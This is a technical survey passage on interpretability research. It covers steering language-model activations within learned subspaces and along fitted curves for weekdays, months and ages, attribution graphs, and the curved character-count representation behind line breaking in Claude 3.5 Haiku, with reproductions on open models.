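A dictionary can reconstruct activations almost perfectly even when later layers don't use what it reconstructs. SASA's CE score of 98.7% on GPT-2 shows that its blocks together preserve most of the model's predictions, but it doesn't show that the model uses any particular block. To test this for one block, researchers change the activation inside its subspace, run the rest of the model and measure how the output changes.

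Such experiments can support three different claims:

- The subspace matters: disturbing it changes the model's predictions about the feature.
- Position selects a value: moving the activation from Monday's position to Thursday's makes the model continue as if the text said Thursday.
- The path has meaning: points between two values stand for something in between, as 20 degrees lies between 10 and 30.

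Seven unconnected points, one for each day, could matter to the output and select the day even if the space between them meant nothing.

### Removing and adding a block

Dalili and Mahdavi intervened on layer 8 of Mistral 7B, using a SASA dictionary with blocks of eight directions. They picked the block whose code length best separated month names from other tokens, and did the same for weekday names. Each prompt gave a sentence containing one of these names, then repeated the sentence but stopped just before the name, as in "The class meets on Monday. The class meets on". They changed the activation on "Monday" and measured the total probability the model gave the seven weekday names as the next word.

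In one experiment they removed the block's subspace. If $P$ is the projection onto the block's decoder directions, the new activation is

$$x \leftarrow x - Px$$

(They applied this to a normalised activation and then undid the normalisation.) In the other experiment, they replaced the name with an unrelated noun such as "lamp" and added a multiple of a steering vector $v$:

$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha v$$

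For months, $v$ is the month block's average contribution on month names in four sentence templates. The tests of $v$ used twelve other templates, with eight nouns in each.

They ran each experiment with three controls: the block that ranked second at detecting the same names, the block for the other concept, and a random subspace or vector. For addition, they gave every control vector the same length as $v$. The table shows the total probability of month names or weekday names.

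| Intervention | Months | Weekdays |
|---|---|---|
| Name present, no change | 86.1% | 90.0% |
| Remove the selected block | 40.9% | 45.2% |
| Remove the second-ranked block | 85.9% | 88.1% |
| Remove the other concept's block | 84.7% | 88.9% |
| Remove a random subspace | 86.1% | 90.0% |
| Noun in place of the name, no change | 5.6% | 5.0% |
| Add the selected block's vector, $\alpha = 1$ | 34.6% | 52.0% |
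| Add the selected block's vector, $\alpha = 2$ | 78.7% | 80.1% |
| Add the second-ranked block's vector, $\alpha = 2$ | 7.2% | 11.3% |
| Add the other concept's vector, $\alpha = 2$ | 7.2% | 8.7% |
| Add a random vector, $\alpha = 2$ | 5.9% | 5.9% |

This is good evidence that the two subspaces affect the model's output. The size of the change can't explain the effect of removal, because subtracting a random vector as long as the removed component left the probabilities at 86.2% and 89.7%. The steering vectors also worked in sentences written for the other concept. In weekday sentences, for example, the month vector raised the probability of month names from 0.6% to 56.8%, although a month rarely fits there. The weak effect of the second-ranked blocks suggests that a block can detect a concept well without much affecting the output.

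After the removal, the model still assigned month names a probability of 40.9%, so it probably gets some of the information from elsewhere. Attention, the mechanism that copies information between tokens, may have passed the name to later tokens before layer 8. Part of the representation may also lie outside the selected block.

These figures don't show that position inside the block selects a month. The score adds up the probabilities of all twelve names, so it would not change if the model switched from March to October. The steering vector is also the same for every month. If the months form a ring, averaging over them largely cancels their differences and leaves what all month names share.

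That average is a single direction, so the addition experiment doesn't require a multidimensional unit. One SAE latent, or the difference between the average activations on month names and on other words, might steer the model just as well. Dalili and Mahdavi tested neither as a control. Their results show that a block can locate a subspace that the model uses, but not that it steers better than a single direction.

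In an introductory figure, they describe moving the activation on a day or month token around its ring, which changes the probabilities of the day or month names, and moving along a curve for age, which makes "senior" more likely than "child". They give no procedure or numbers, and they describe this next to rings drawn from principal components of the activations. The same figure shows the ring of months inside one SASA block, but they do not say that they moved along it. So for Mistral 7B, the best measured evidence that position on the circle selects a value is still the experiment in which Engels and colleagues replaced one day's position with another's, also at layer 8.

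### Moving between concept centres

Bhalla and colleagues averaged Llama 3.1 8B's activations for each value of a quantity, such as all the "Wednesday" tokens, and then moved activations from one average to another in small steps. They did this on tasks whose answer depends on the quantity, such as naming a colour from its hex code or describing a temperature in words. The probabilities of the answers changed smoothly along the way, so they conclude that the manifolds influence behaviour.

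Their main evidence is a set of plots of token probabilities, without a measure of smoothness or a comparison with another path. A smooth plot is also weak evidence that the path has meaning. Suppose the model's logits for two answers, Wednesday and Thursday, each change linearly as the activation moves a fraction $t$ of the way between the averages. If these are the only likely answers, then

$$P(\text{Thursday}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + ct)}}$$

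for some constants $a$ and $c$. This is a smooth S-shaped curve, whether or not any natural activation lies between the two days. Temperature offers a better test. If the path from cold to hot passes through "mild", the model treats the space between as a scale. If "cold" fades directly into "hot", it may only be mixing two answers.

Fel and colleagues applied block-sparse dictionaries to SDXL, an image generator, and report a variety of manifolds along which they could steer the generated images. To show that a path along a manifold is meaningful, researchers would need to measure a property of each image, such as the angle of a face, and check that it changes steadily along the path. An image generator has no short list of answer words whose probabilities they could compare instead.

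### Straight lines and curves in Llama 3.1 8B

Wurgaft and colleagues compared two kinds of path in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B addition problems about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as "What is four days after Monday?". At layer 28, on the last token, they averaged the activations of all problems with the same answer. They reduced these averages to 64 principal components and fitted a smooth curve $s$ through them. They fitted a second curve, the output curve, through the model's average output distributions without intervention.

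They then steered from one answer to another in 50 steps, along two paths. The straight path mixes the two average activations $h_0$ and $h_1$:

$$\pi_{\text{line}}(t) = (1-t)\,h_0 + t\,h_1$$

The curved path mixes the answers' positions $u_0$ and $u_1$ along the fitted curve:

$$\pi_{\text{curve}}(t) = s\big((1-t)\,u_0 + t\,u_1\big)$$

Moving along the curve shifted probability through the values in order, for example from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday. Along the straight line, probability tended to jump between non-neighbouring values, which Wurgaft and colleagues call teleportation.

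Geometry alone would produce something like this. On an ideal flat ring, the straight line from Monday to Thursday passes the centre at a distance of 22% of the radius. Only 29% of the line lies in the Tuesday and Wednesday sectors, compared with 67% of the path around the ring.

To put a number on the difference, Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far the steered output $p$ was from the nearest distribution $q$ on the output curve:

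$$d = -\log \sum_i \sqrt{p_i\, q_i}$$

The sum inside the logarithm is an overlap, which is 1 if the two distributions are identical. They added up $d$ over the 50 steps. The last two columns of the table convert their totals into a typical overlap per step.

| Task | Total distance, curve | Total distance, line | Typical overlap, curve | Typical overlap, line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
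| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.90 | 0.76 |

The straight line's total is about 2.8 times the curve's on average, but the gap is substantial only for letters and ages. For weekdays and months, both paths stay close to natural outputs. The measure also can't detect whether a path skips the values in between. An output that stayed on Monday and then switched instantly to Thursday would have a distance near zero throughout, because both are natural outputs. The measure is therefore evidence that the curve produces fewer unnatural mixtures, while the evidence for the order of the values comes from the plots.

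### Why the two paths are not a fair match

Wurgaft and colleagues changed only the 64 principal components on the curved path, keeping the rest of each prompt's activation, but on the straight path they replaced the whole activation with a mixture of averages, which erases everything specific to the prompt. This erasure may account for some of the extra distance. Comparing the endpoints would help show how much, because the two paths agree there within the 64 components, so any gap must come from the rest of the activation.

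A second difficulty is that the fitted curve passes exactly through the model's average activation for every answer. Between Monday and Thursday, it passes through the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday, and between two ages, it passes through the average for every whole number. Correct answers at those points show that position selects a value. Only the stretches between neighbouring averages test whether the path has meaning. The curve also has an advantage over the straight path, which is not fitted to the intermediate averages.

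Steering along short straight lines from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday would distinguish the two explanations. This path passes through the same averages as the smooth curve but is straight between them. On an ideal weekday ring, it stays at least 90% of the radius away from the centre. If steering along it works as well as steering along the smooth curve, the benefit comes from visiting the intermediate values, not from curvature.

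Layer 28 is close to the end of a 32-layer model, so the activation on the last token probably reflects mostly the answer the model is about to give. This would make a close match between the activation curve and the output curve less surprising. In "Spokes", Gupta and colleagues moved a weekday activation around its ring at layer 2 of the same model and found that the output changed in seven steps. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments steer outputs directly, and they leave the intermediate quantities that the model uses to reach an answer for later work.

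### Searching for the path instead of choosing it

In a reverse experiment, Wurgaft and colleagues searched for activations that would produce a given path along the output curve. The search began at the straight line and could freely change 32 of the principal components. If the curve in activation space had no special role, the search could have settled on many other paths.

The paths the search found were closer to the fitted curve than the straight line was. Their $R^2$ with the curve was 0.77 for weekdays (0.42 for the straight line), 0.75 for months (0.32), 0.78 for letters (0.23) and 0.47 for ages (0.24). This is better evidence than the direct comparison, because the search did not have to pass through particular averages. But the target outputs still passed through the intermediate answers, which could have steered the search towards the activations that normally produce those answers.

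Two choices may have raised the scores. The $R^2$ covers only directions in which the fitted curve extends, so a found path could deviate in other directions without lowering the score. On every task except weekdays, the search also included a small penalty that kept the length of the activation near that of the endpoints. This may have favoured curved paths, because activations on a straight line through the middle of a ring would be shorter.

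Wurgaft and colleagues repeated the experiment with a small video model and got an even closer match. They trained the model to predict frames of a car in a valley, then steered the activation that represents the car's position. The paths they found lay at an average distance of 0.29 from the fitted curve, compared with 2.22 for the straight line. But the "output" here was a distribution over positions that they calculated from the activation's distances to points on that same curve, so matching the output nearly forces the activation back onto the curve. The decoded frames are more informative. Steering along the curve moved the car smoothly up the hill, while steering along the straight line produced blurred or ambiguous cars and then a jump.

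They also steered in two dimensions. They assigned arbitrary words to a five-by-five grid and gave Llama 3.1 8B a random walk of 2,048 words on it, from which the model learned which words are neighbours. They then fitted a surface to the activations. Moving along one coordinate of the surface changed the row and left the column nearly the same, and moving along the other did the reverse. This is the most direct demonstration that position selects a value in more than one dimension. The evidence is plots averaged over five prompts, and they did not measure how much the other coordinate moved.

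### A decisive comparison

A test of straight against curved steering should replace the same components of the activation and use the same endpoints for both paths. It also needs a definition of "equal strength", because moving the same fraction $t$ along each path covers different distances. From Monday to Thursday, the path around an ideal ring is 2.7 radii long and the straight line is 1.95. Researchers could match the distance from the original activation, or match the probability of the target answer and compare the side effects.

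Researchers should leave the values in between out when they fit the curve. With ages, for example, they could fit it through every fifth age and check whether moving to the position for 43 makes the model answer 43. The chain of short straight lines would then be a strong alternative, since it gives its own position for 43. Steering a single SAE latent equally far would test the suggestion by Bhalla and colleagues that such steering fails because it leaves the manifold.

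The score should not depend only on the output curve, because that curve comes from the same problems as the activations. Wurgaft and colleagues measured only the next token. Testing longer texts would show whether steering makes the model less fluent or less accurate on other facts. Repeating the test at early and late layers would show where in the network, if anywhere, the path has meaning.

The two paths in their experiment share endpoints, but the experiment meets few of the other conditions, so it does not settle the question. Their curves also relied on labelled answers and, for letters and ages, on the known order of the values. They note that a label-free method would make steering along manifolds much more widely useful. A learned block could supply the subspace for such a method, but the order of the values inside it would still need another source. Dalili and Mahdavi likewise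 say that learning a subspace does not automatically provide interpretable coordinates within it.

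## Attribution graphs that include continuous quantities

Steering inside one subspace can show that a model uses it, but not how earlier layers compute its contents or what later layers do with them. To follow a whole computation, researchers use an attribution graph, which estimates how the latents active on one prompt contribute to each other and to the predicted next token. Each node is a single latent, so a continuous quantity appears as several nodes, and those nodes change with its value. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) traced one such quantity, the number of characters in a line of text, through Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found a curve underlying the latents but had to fit it by hand.

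### How to build an attribution graph

Each layer of a language model has an attention step, which copies information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which transforms each token's activation separately. Feed-forward blocks are nonlinear, which makes contributions hard to trace through them. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replace them with a transcoder. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it takes the input of a feed-forward block and predicts the block's output, instead of rebuilding its own input. In their cross-layer version, a latent reads the activation at one layer and adds to the predicted outputs of that layer and all later ones:

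$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \leq \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$, $a^\ell$ holds the values of that layer's latents, and $\hat{y}^\ell$ is the predicted output of the feed-forward block. Training minimises the prediction error plus a sparsity penalty. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million latents, about 235 of them active per token, and a normalised error of 21.7%.

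Replacing the real outputs with the predicted ones gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer test model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. Small errors compound from layer to layer, so Ameisen and colleagues build a more exact version for each prompt they study. They add the transcoder's errors back in and freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their original values on that prompt. This local replacement model gives exactly the original output. Its only remaining nonlinearity is the threshold at which each latent turns on.

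The graph's nodes are the active latents on each token, the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the likely next tokens. The edge from a source latent $s$ to a target latent $t$ has the weight

$$e_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's value and $w_{s \to t}$ is the effect of one unit of $s$ on the target's score before the threshold, summed over all linear paths between them. The incoming edges of a latent add up to its score, so the graph splits each latent's activity exactly into contributions.

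A short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edges and rescale those entering each node so that they sum to one. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, the influence of each node on each other node along paths of any length is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Pruning an attribution graph keeps the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. This usually removes about 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. On one prompt that asked for an acronym, the default setting left 55 nodes.

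Pruned graphs often still have hundreds of nodes, so researchers merge nodes that play the same role on the prompt into supernodes. For example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three latents respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts, but only the word's first letter matters here, so they form one supernode. Ameisen and colleagues grouped the nodes by hand. They tried clustering by decoder direction and by the graph's connections, but no automatic method produced all the groups they needed.

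The graph describes the replacement model, so the influences it shows need testing on the original model. Ameisen and colleagues changed single latents in the original model and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the effects on later latents and the influences that the graph assigned. When they made the same changes in both models, the effects on activations one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew substantially over more layers.

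Another limitation of freezing attention is that the graph includes the information attention copies between tokens, but not why the model attended to those tokens. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph linked the answer "B" to the token "B" in the list of options, but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. This matters for line breaking because the model compares two quantities inside the attention step.

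### Why a continuous quantity takes many nodes

When latents tile a manifold, only those near the current value are active. In the line-breaking graph, two latents for the character count were active on the last word of the prompt. One fires at counts of about 35 to 55 and the other at about 45 to 65, though the count there was 42, just below the second range. The same sentence in a longer line would activate other latents and give a graph with different nodes, although the model would be doing the same thing. Ameisen and colleagues note that this makes it hard to check whether a mechanism generalises across prompts.

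Splitting a quantity across several latents also adds edges to the graph. If three latents represent one quantity and four represent another that depends on it, the graph can contain up to twelve edges for that one dependency. None of these edges shows that the three latents represent neighbouring positions on one scale.

Ameisen and colleagues found a similar pattern in addition. For 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When they suppressed the latents for numbers ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, so it got the approximate size right but the last digit wrong. In the smaller test model, 2,931 latents were prominent on two-digit addition.

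Addition also needs latents for pairs of values. A latent adds up its inputs and applies a threshold, so it can't fire for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 without also firing for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. A general "sum is 5" latent therefore can't take the two numbers as its direct inputs. The transcoder has intermediate latents that work like entries in a lookup table, such as one that fires for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9.

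Other researchers have described the same numbers as angles on circles of different periods, like the circles Feucht and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B. Ameisen and colleagues interpret their latents as high-precision and low-precision versions of that method. They did not fit the curves for addition, so the correspondence is only approximate.

### The line-breaking task

Emails, legal rulings and source code often have lines of limited width. To predict where a line ends, a model has to know how many characters the line already has, how long earlier lines were, and whether the next word fits. It has to work this out from tokens, which aren't labelled with their length.

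The main test prompt has lines of up to 50 characters. Its unfinished last line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42, and the next word is "aluminum". With its space and full stop, the word needs ten characters, so it doesn't fit, and Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts a line break with probability 0.79.

Gurnee and colleagues drew the graph with latents from a 10-million-latent crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers at once. On this prompt, latents for the current position and for the width of the previous line feed latents for the distance to the limit. These combine with latents for the planned next word to activate latents that promote a line break.

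To study each step on more than one prompt, they wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted the line breaks with high probability at every width.

### A curve beneath ten latents

Gurnee and colleagues averaged each latent's value at every character count and found ten whose averages rose and fell smoothly with the count. Each is active over a range of counts, and the ranges are wider at higher counts. For most counts, two of the ten are active.

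Six principal components captured 95% of the variance between the average layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150. These averages lie along a twisting curve that resembles a helix in the first three components. The curve has intrinsic dimension 1 and an embedding dimension of about 6. Decoding from the ten latents alone gave nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near the decoder directions.

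A linear probe also predicted the count after layer 1 with an $R^2$ of 0.985. This is compatible with a curved representation, because a curve can advance steadily along one direction while bending in others. Gurnee and colleagues argue that a straight line would work poorly, because keeping 150 positions distinguishable would require either very long activations at high counts or very small steps between neighbours. Normalisation makes this worse, because points along a ray become nearly identical once they are scaled to the same length.

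In six dimensions the curve also ripples. Averages for nearby counts have similar directions, those further apart have negative cosine similarity, and those further still have positive similarity again. An idealised version explains why. Suppose the vector for count $i$ consists of circles with one, two, three or more turns:

$$v(i) = \left(c_1 \cos \omega i,\ c_1 \sin \omega i,\ c_2 \cos 2\omega i,\ c_2 \sin 2\omega i,\ \ldots\right)$$

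The inner product of two such vectors depends only on the distance between the counts:

$$v(i) \cdot v(k) = \sum_m c_m^2 \cos\big(m\omega(i - k)\big)$$

With more circles, the peak at $i = k$ becomes narrower, so the model can distinguish counts more finely. The space has room for only a few circles, so the cosines don't cancel completely away from the peak, and smaller bumps remain. Gurnee and colleagues prove that cutting off the series this way gives the best low-dimensional approximation to vectors that resemble only their neighbours. On the real curve, such circles explained at most 10% less variance than the same number of principal components.

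They tested the six-dimensional subspace in two ways. Removing it at one early layer raised the model's prediction loss by a large amount only where the next token was a line break. They compared this with removing a random subspace of the same size. For the second test, they changed the apparent count at the end of the aluminum prompt by replacing

$$x \leftarrow x - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

where $\mu_c$ is the average activation at count $c$. They did this at three early layers and on the last two tokens, adjusting the count on the earlier token to match. Replacing only the part inside the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

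These interventions are good evidence that the position on the curve selects a count. They are weaker evidence that the count is continuous, because averages can trace a smooth curve even if single activations jump between a few states. Gurnee and colleagues did not run the kind of sensitivity test that revealed seven spokes in the weekday ring. The logistic probes they trained had a root mean square error of about five characters, so single activations do scatter around the curve.

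Dictionaries of three sizes tiled the curve in nearly the same way. Gurnee and colleagues take this as a sign that the runaway tiling Michaud and colleagues warned about doesn't occur here. But they also found three latents that cover the same counts, one of which responds more on long lines and another near the end of a line.

### Where the count comes from

The character count for the current line builds up in the first two layers, mostly through attention. The heads that count attend to the previous line break for the first few tokens of a line, then spread their attention over recent tokens. The attention remaining on the line break gives a rough number of tokens, which the head converts to characters at about four per token. The head then adjusts the estimate up if the tokens it attends to are long, or down if they are short.

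The output of each first-layer head lies almost on a straight line, and only their sum is curved. Five of these heads together predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and eleven heads across both layers reach 0.97. A graph of single latents doesn't show what each head contributes, because the latents take the heads' summed output as input.

### Rotating one curve against another

The model represents the width of a line on the line-break token, using a separate family of latents and a separate curve. To detect that a line is nearly full, the model has to compare the current count with a width stored several tokens earlier.

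An attention head makes such comparisons by computing a query vector from the current token and a key vector from each earlier token, then attending most to the token whose key has the largest inner product with the query. In the ordinary activation, the directions for count $i$ and width $k$ match best when $i = k$, but their cosine is only about 0.25. Inside one head, which Gurnee and colleagues call a boundary head, the cosine reaches nearly 1, and the directions match best when the count is slightly smaller than the width. The head therefore attends to the previous line break when the line is almost full. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

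In the idealised version, the head turns circle $m$ by the angle $m\omega\epsilon$. This moves every point along the curve by the same $\epsilon$ characters, so the inner product becomes

$$v(i + \epsilon) \cdot v(k) = \sum_m c_m^2 \cos\big(m\omega(i + \epsilon - k)\big)$$

with its peak at $i = k - \epsilon$. The same rotation works for every line width. On a straight line this would be impossible, because the inner product of a count and a width would be proportional to $i \cdot k$. It would keep growing with the count and have no peak near the end of the line.

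The model uses several boundary heads with different offsets. One head's output is similar at 5 and 17 remaining characters, so that head alone could not distinguish them. Another head's output changes most between 10 and 20 remaining characters, and a third's between 5 and 15. Each head's output is nearly one-dimensional, but their sum forms a curve with evenly spaced points, and two principal components capture 92% of its variance. After finding the first boundary head, Gurnee and colleagues correctly predicted there would be others, because one head could not produce the curvature.

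They repeated both interventions on this two-dimensional space. As before, removing it did large damage only before line breaks. Replacing the average for the true number of remaining characters with the average for a different number changed the probability of a line break after "called".

### Whether the next word fits

At about 90% of the model's depth, the number of remaining characters and the length of the next token lie on two gently curved lines in perpendicular subspaces. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each number of remaining characters and for each token length, with values from 1 to 15, then added the two averages for every combination. Because the subspaces are perpendicular, a plane in three dimensions separates the combinations in which the token fits from those in which it doesn't, so a linear readout can compare the two numbers.

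On real text, the plane distinguished tokens before a line break from other tokens with an AUC of 0.91. This means that it ranks a random token that precedes a line break above a random other token 91% of the time. Some of the errors come from the plane and some from the model's prediction of the next word. The averages used the true next token in place of that prediction, and the analysis leaves out words that span several tokens.

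The most influential latent in the attribution graph fires when the next word would overflow the line. Its two strongest inputs are a latent that promotes the word "aluminum" and one that detects the approaching end of the line. Gurnee and colleagues also found latents with the opposite effect, which fire when the next word just fits and make a line break less likely.

Gurnee and colleagues used the mechanism to build what they call a visual illusion. In records of code changes, the characters "@@" mark where a line count may need to restart, and some counting heads attend to them. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum prompt drew the heads' attention away from the line breaks and disrupted the prediction. Of 180 two-character strings, most had a moderate effect and left the line break as the top prediction. The few that disrupted it strongly were mostly related to code or delimiters, and many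 of these also drew the heads' attention away. These results support the account of the heads without relying on the averages that Gurnee and colleagues fitted.

### What the graph supplied and what people added

The latents and the graph pointed to the right quantities, layers and tokens, but all the curves came from further analysis.

| Step | From the dictionary and graph | What the researchers added |
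|---|---|---|
| Character count | Latents that fire over ranges of counts | Text with known counts, a choice of ten latents, averages for 150 counts, principal components |
| Line width | Latents on line-break tokens | Probes for each width |
| Remaining characters | Latents for the approaching boundary, and a link to the head that activates them | A comparison of the two curves inside the head, a search for other heads, averages and principal components |
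| Break decision | Latents that fire when the next word is too long, and their inputs | Separate averages for each quantity, their sums for every pair of values, a separating plane |

To connect the graph to the boundary head, Gurnee and colleagues used a method that Kamath and colleagues published in 2025, which attributes an attention score to pairs of latents. The strongest pair was a latent for a previous line of 40 to 60 characters and a latent for a current count of 35 to 50. The basic graph would not show this comparison because it freezes attention.

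The automatic part was essential, because Gurnee and colleagues made little progress when they first tried to find the mechanism with probes and interventions alone. They did not yet know that the model stores count and width separately, or that it stores width only on the line-break token, and they began with one-dimensional probes. The latents were also hard to interpret from ordinary text, where dozens seemed vaguely related to line breaks. Their differences became clear only on the artificially wrapped text.

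They consider both descriptions true, but the one made of latents needlessly complicated, and they call the extra effort a "complexity tax". The curve reduces the tax here because someone could name the quantity and produce text with known values of it. They describe their result as "an existence proof more than a general recipe", and they relied on the latents alone for the parts of the computation that involve meaning, such as choosing "aluminum".

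### Reproductions on open models

Nobody outside Anthropic can inspect the activations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so reproductions have to use other models. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and tested several families of models. It measured how often each model's top prediction was a line break where one belonged. It then trained a linear probe for the character count at every layer and took the principal components of the average activations at the layer with the best probe.

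| Model | Correct line breaks | Best layer | Probe $R^2$ | Variance in three components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12.3 to 19.7% (all sizes) | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% |
| Pythia 160M | 36.1% | 3 | 0.744 | 95.4% |
| Pythia 410M | 63.8% | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | not reported | 5 | 0.791 | 97.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.9% | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 63.9 to 75.1% (all sizes) | 18 | 0.491 | 98.2% |

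Most of the stronger models have a smooth, ordered curve like Claude 3.5 Haiku's. GPT-2, which does poorly even at its largest size, has a much less orderly curve. The far smaller Pythia 410M does well, so T-Tech suggests that exposure to wrapped text during training matters more than size.

In the original work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the count was already easy to read after layer 1, but in the open models the best layer was never among the first two. Three components captured about 95% of the curve's variance in the open models, compared with six in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

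Part of this may come from the test itself. T-Tech used a single width of 150, so the number of characters since the last line break always determined the number remaining. A probe for the count could therefore have detected the number remaining instead, which the model computes later. The original study separated the two quantities by using many widths. T-Tech also found that, in the three strongest models it measured this way, the curve makes one turn in about 155 positions, which is close to the wrapping width. That match might come from analysing exactly 150 positions. Repeating the test at a second width would show whether it does.

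The table also shows that a high probe score doesn't guarantee that a model is good at finding line breaks. Pythia 160M has a higher $R^2$ than Gemma 3 4B but finds far fewer line breaks than any Gemma 3 model. A linear probe may miss a count that a model stores mainly in the curved part of its representation.

T-Tech then looked for the count in public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. It found latents that fire over limited ranges of positions, and the peaks of the top 20 covered almost the whole line. Projecting the average activations onto the span of selected decoder directions gave nearly the same curve. Automatically written labels often missed that these latents track position, and Gurnee and colleagues had similar trouble. All of T-Tech's evidence is correlational, so the evidence for the curve's causal role comes from the experiments with Claude 3.5 Haiku.

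A partial reproduction on Llama 3.1 8B, HarmlessAI's *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (2026), also reports a result contrary to the original.

### Automatic supernodes

Merging nodes by hand takes one to two hours per graph, according to *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026). Several groups have automated the merging, and their methods could in principle also group the latents that each cover part of one quantity's range.

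*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups nodes by what they do on a set of prompts. Its nodes are feed-forward neurons, though the method would also work with latents. For each neuron, it computes how much each prompt token contributed to the neuron's activity and how much the neuron contributed to each likely next token. Two neurons are similar if both sets of contributions match, on average, over the prompts where both neurons appear. Spectral clustering then forms the groups, and language models write and score a label for each.

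They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with questions such as what the capital of the state containing Dallas is. Switching off the group labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised the probability of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. In a second test, a prompt got the model to give harmful advice about pills in 28% of its answers. Switching off one group raised this to 88%, but also raised the share of incoherent answers from 5% to 21%.

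This method would probably split up the latents for a continuous quantity. Arora and colleagues separate nodes with opposite effects on the output, so that steering a group has a consistent effect. But if the quantity has a threshold, values on either side of it have opposite effects. For example, latents for three remaining characters promote a line break before a ten-letter word and latents for twelve oppose it, so the method would put them in different groups although they lie on the same curve. Latents for distant values also rarely appear on the same prompt, and when they don't, their similarity is zero by definition.

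Patel and colleagues instead have GPT-5 mini describe each transcoder latent from the texts that activate it and then sort the descriptions into named groups. This costs about 3 to 6 cents for a heavily pruned graph. On 100 two-step questions about capitals, the method found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97. In an automated test, a language model was given a group's description and had to pick which of ten latents belonged to the group. It succeeded 81% of the time for groups from the 50 most influential latents and 67% of the time for groups made by people.

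The method did worse on arithmetic, where Patel and colleagues say its labels are too coarse to capture the known structure. Line breaking might be harder still, because the latents' descriptions would have to identify ranges of character counts, which ordinary labels tend to miss. GPT-5 mini is also instructed to exclude most groups based on punctuation, sentence structure or the form of a token, so it might remove the relevant latents.

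Birardi and Paulo's probe prompting, from November 2025, also produces supernodes. As Patel and colleagues describe it, a language model writes prompts related to the original, and the method groups latents by their activations across those prompts. This comes closest to the procedure Gurnee and colleagues followed by hand. If the prompts varied one quantity in known steps, each latent's activations would show which values it responds to. But someone would first have to choose the quantity, and the method would still produce groups of latents.

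All three methods return labelled sets of nodes, not coordinates along a manifold. A supernode called "position in the line" would show that the model tracks the position, but not that the count is 42 or that moving it by ten would change the prediction. The supernode's total activity would not reveal the count either, since the latents in a tiling can have the same total activity at different values.

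### Nodes with coordinates

In October 2025, Gurnee and colleagues called for methods that detect such manifolds without supervision. The automatic grouping methods don't do this, since they start from single latents or neurons and don't look for a shared curve. A more direct approach would make each node a block, like the blocks in the dictionaries of Fel and colleagues or Dalili and Mahdavi.

The mathematics of the graph would carry over. Suppose a source block $s$ has coordinates $z_s$ and a matrix of decoder directions $D_s$, and a target block $t$ has an encoder matrix $E_t$. With attention frozen, a fixed linear map $J$ connects the place where the source writes to the place where the target reads. The target's coordinates before selection are then

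$$h_t = \sum_s M_{s \to t}\, z_s, \qquad M_{s \to t} = E_t\, J\, D_s$$

Each edge becomes a small matrix $M_{s \to t}$ instead of a number, and this matrix could show, for example, that one quantity is a shifted copy of another. If every block has one dimension, $M_{s \to t}$ is the ordinary weight $w_{s \to t}$. Pruning still requires a single number for each edge. One choice is the component of $M_{s \to t}\, z_s$ along $h_t$, because these components add up to the length of $h_t$, just as ordinary edges add up to a latent's score.

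Line breaking would also require blocks in the attention step. If the query comes from a block $q$ and the key from a block $k$, their contribution to the attention score is

$$z_q^\top \left(D_q^\top\, W_Q^\top\, W_K\, D_k\right) z_k$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the head's query and key matrices. With ten latents for the count and ten for the width, there would be 100 separate weights to interpret. With two six-dimensional blocks there would be one six-by-six matrix, and the offset of a boundary head would appear in it as a rotation.

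The block dictionaries tested so far reconstruct activations, so researchers would first have to train block transcoders that can replace the model's nonlinear feed-forward layers. Training would also have to keep the character count and the line width in separate blocks, which block sparsity doesn't guarantee. Even if a block represented only the count, its coordinates would be unlabelled, so researchers would still have to run text with known counts through the model to learn which point means 42 characters.
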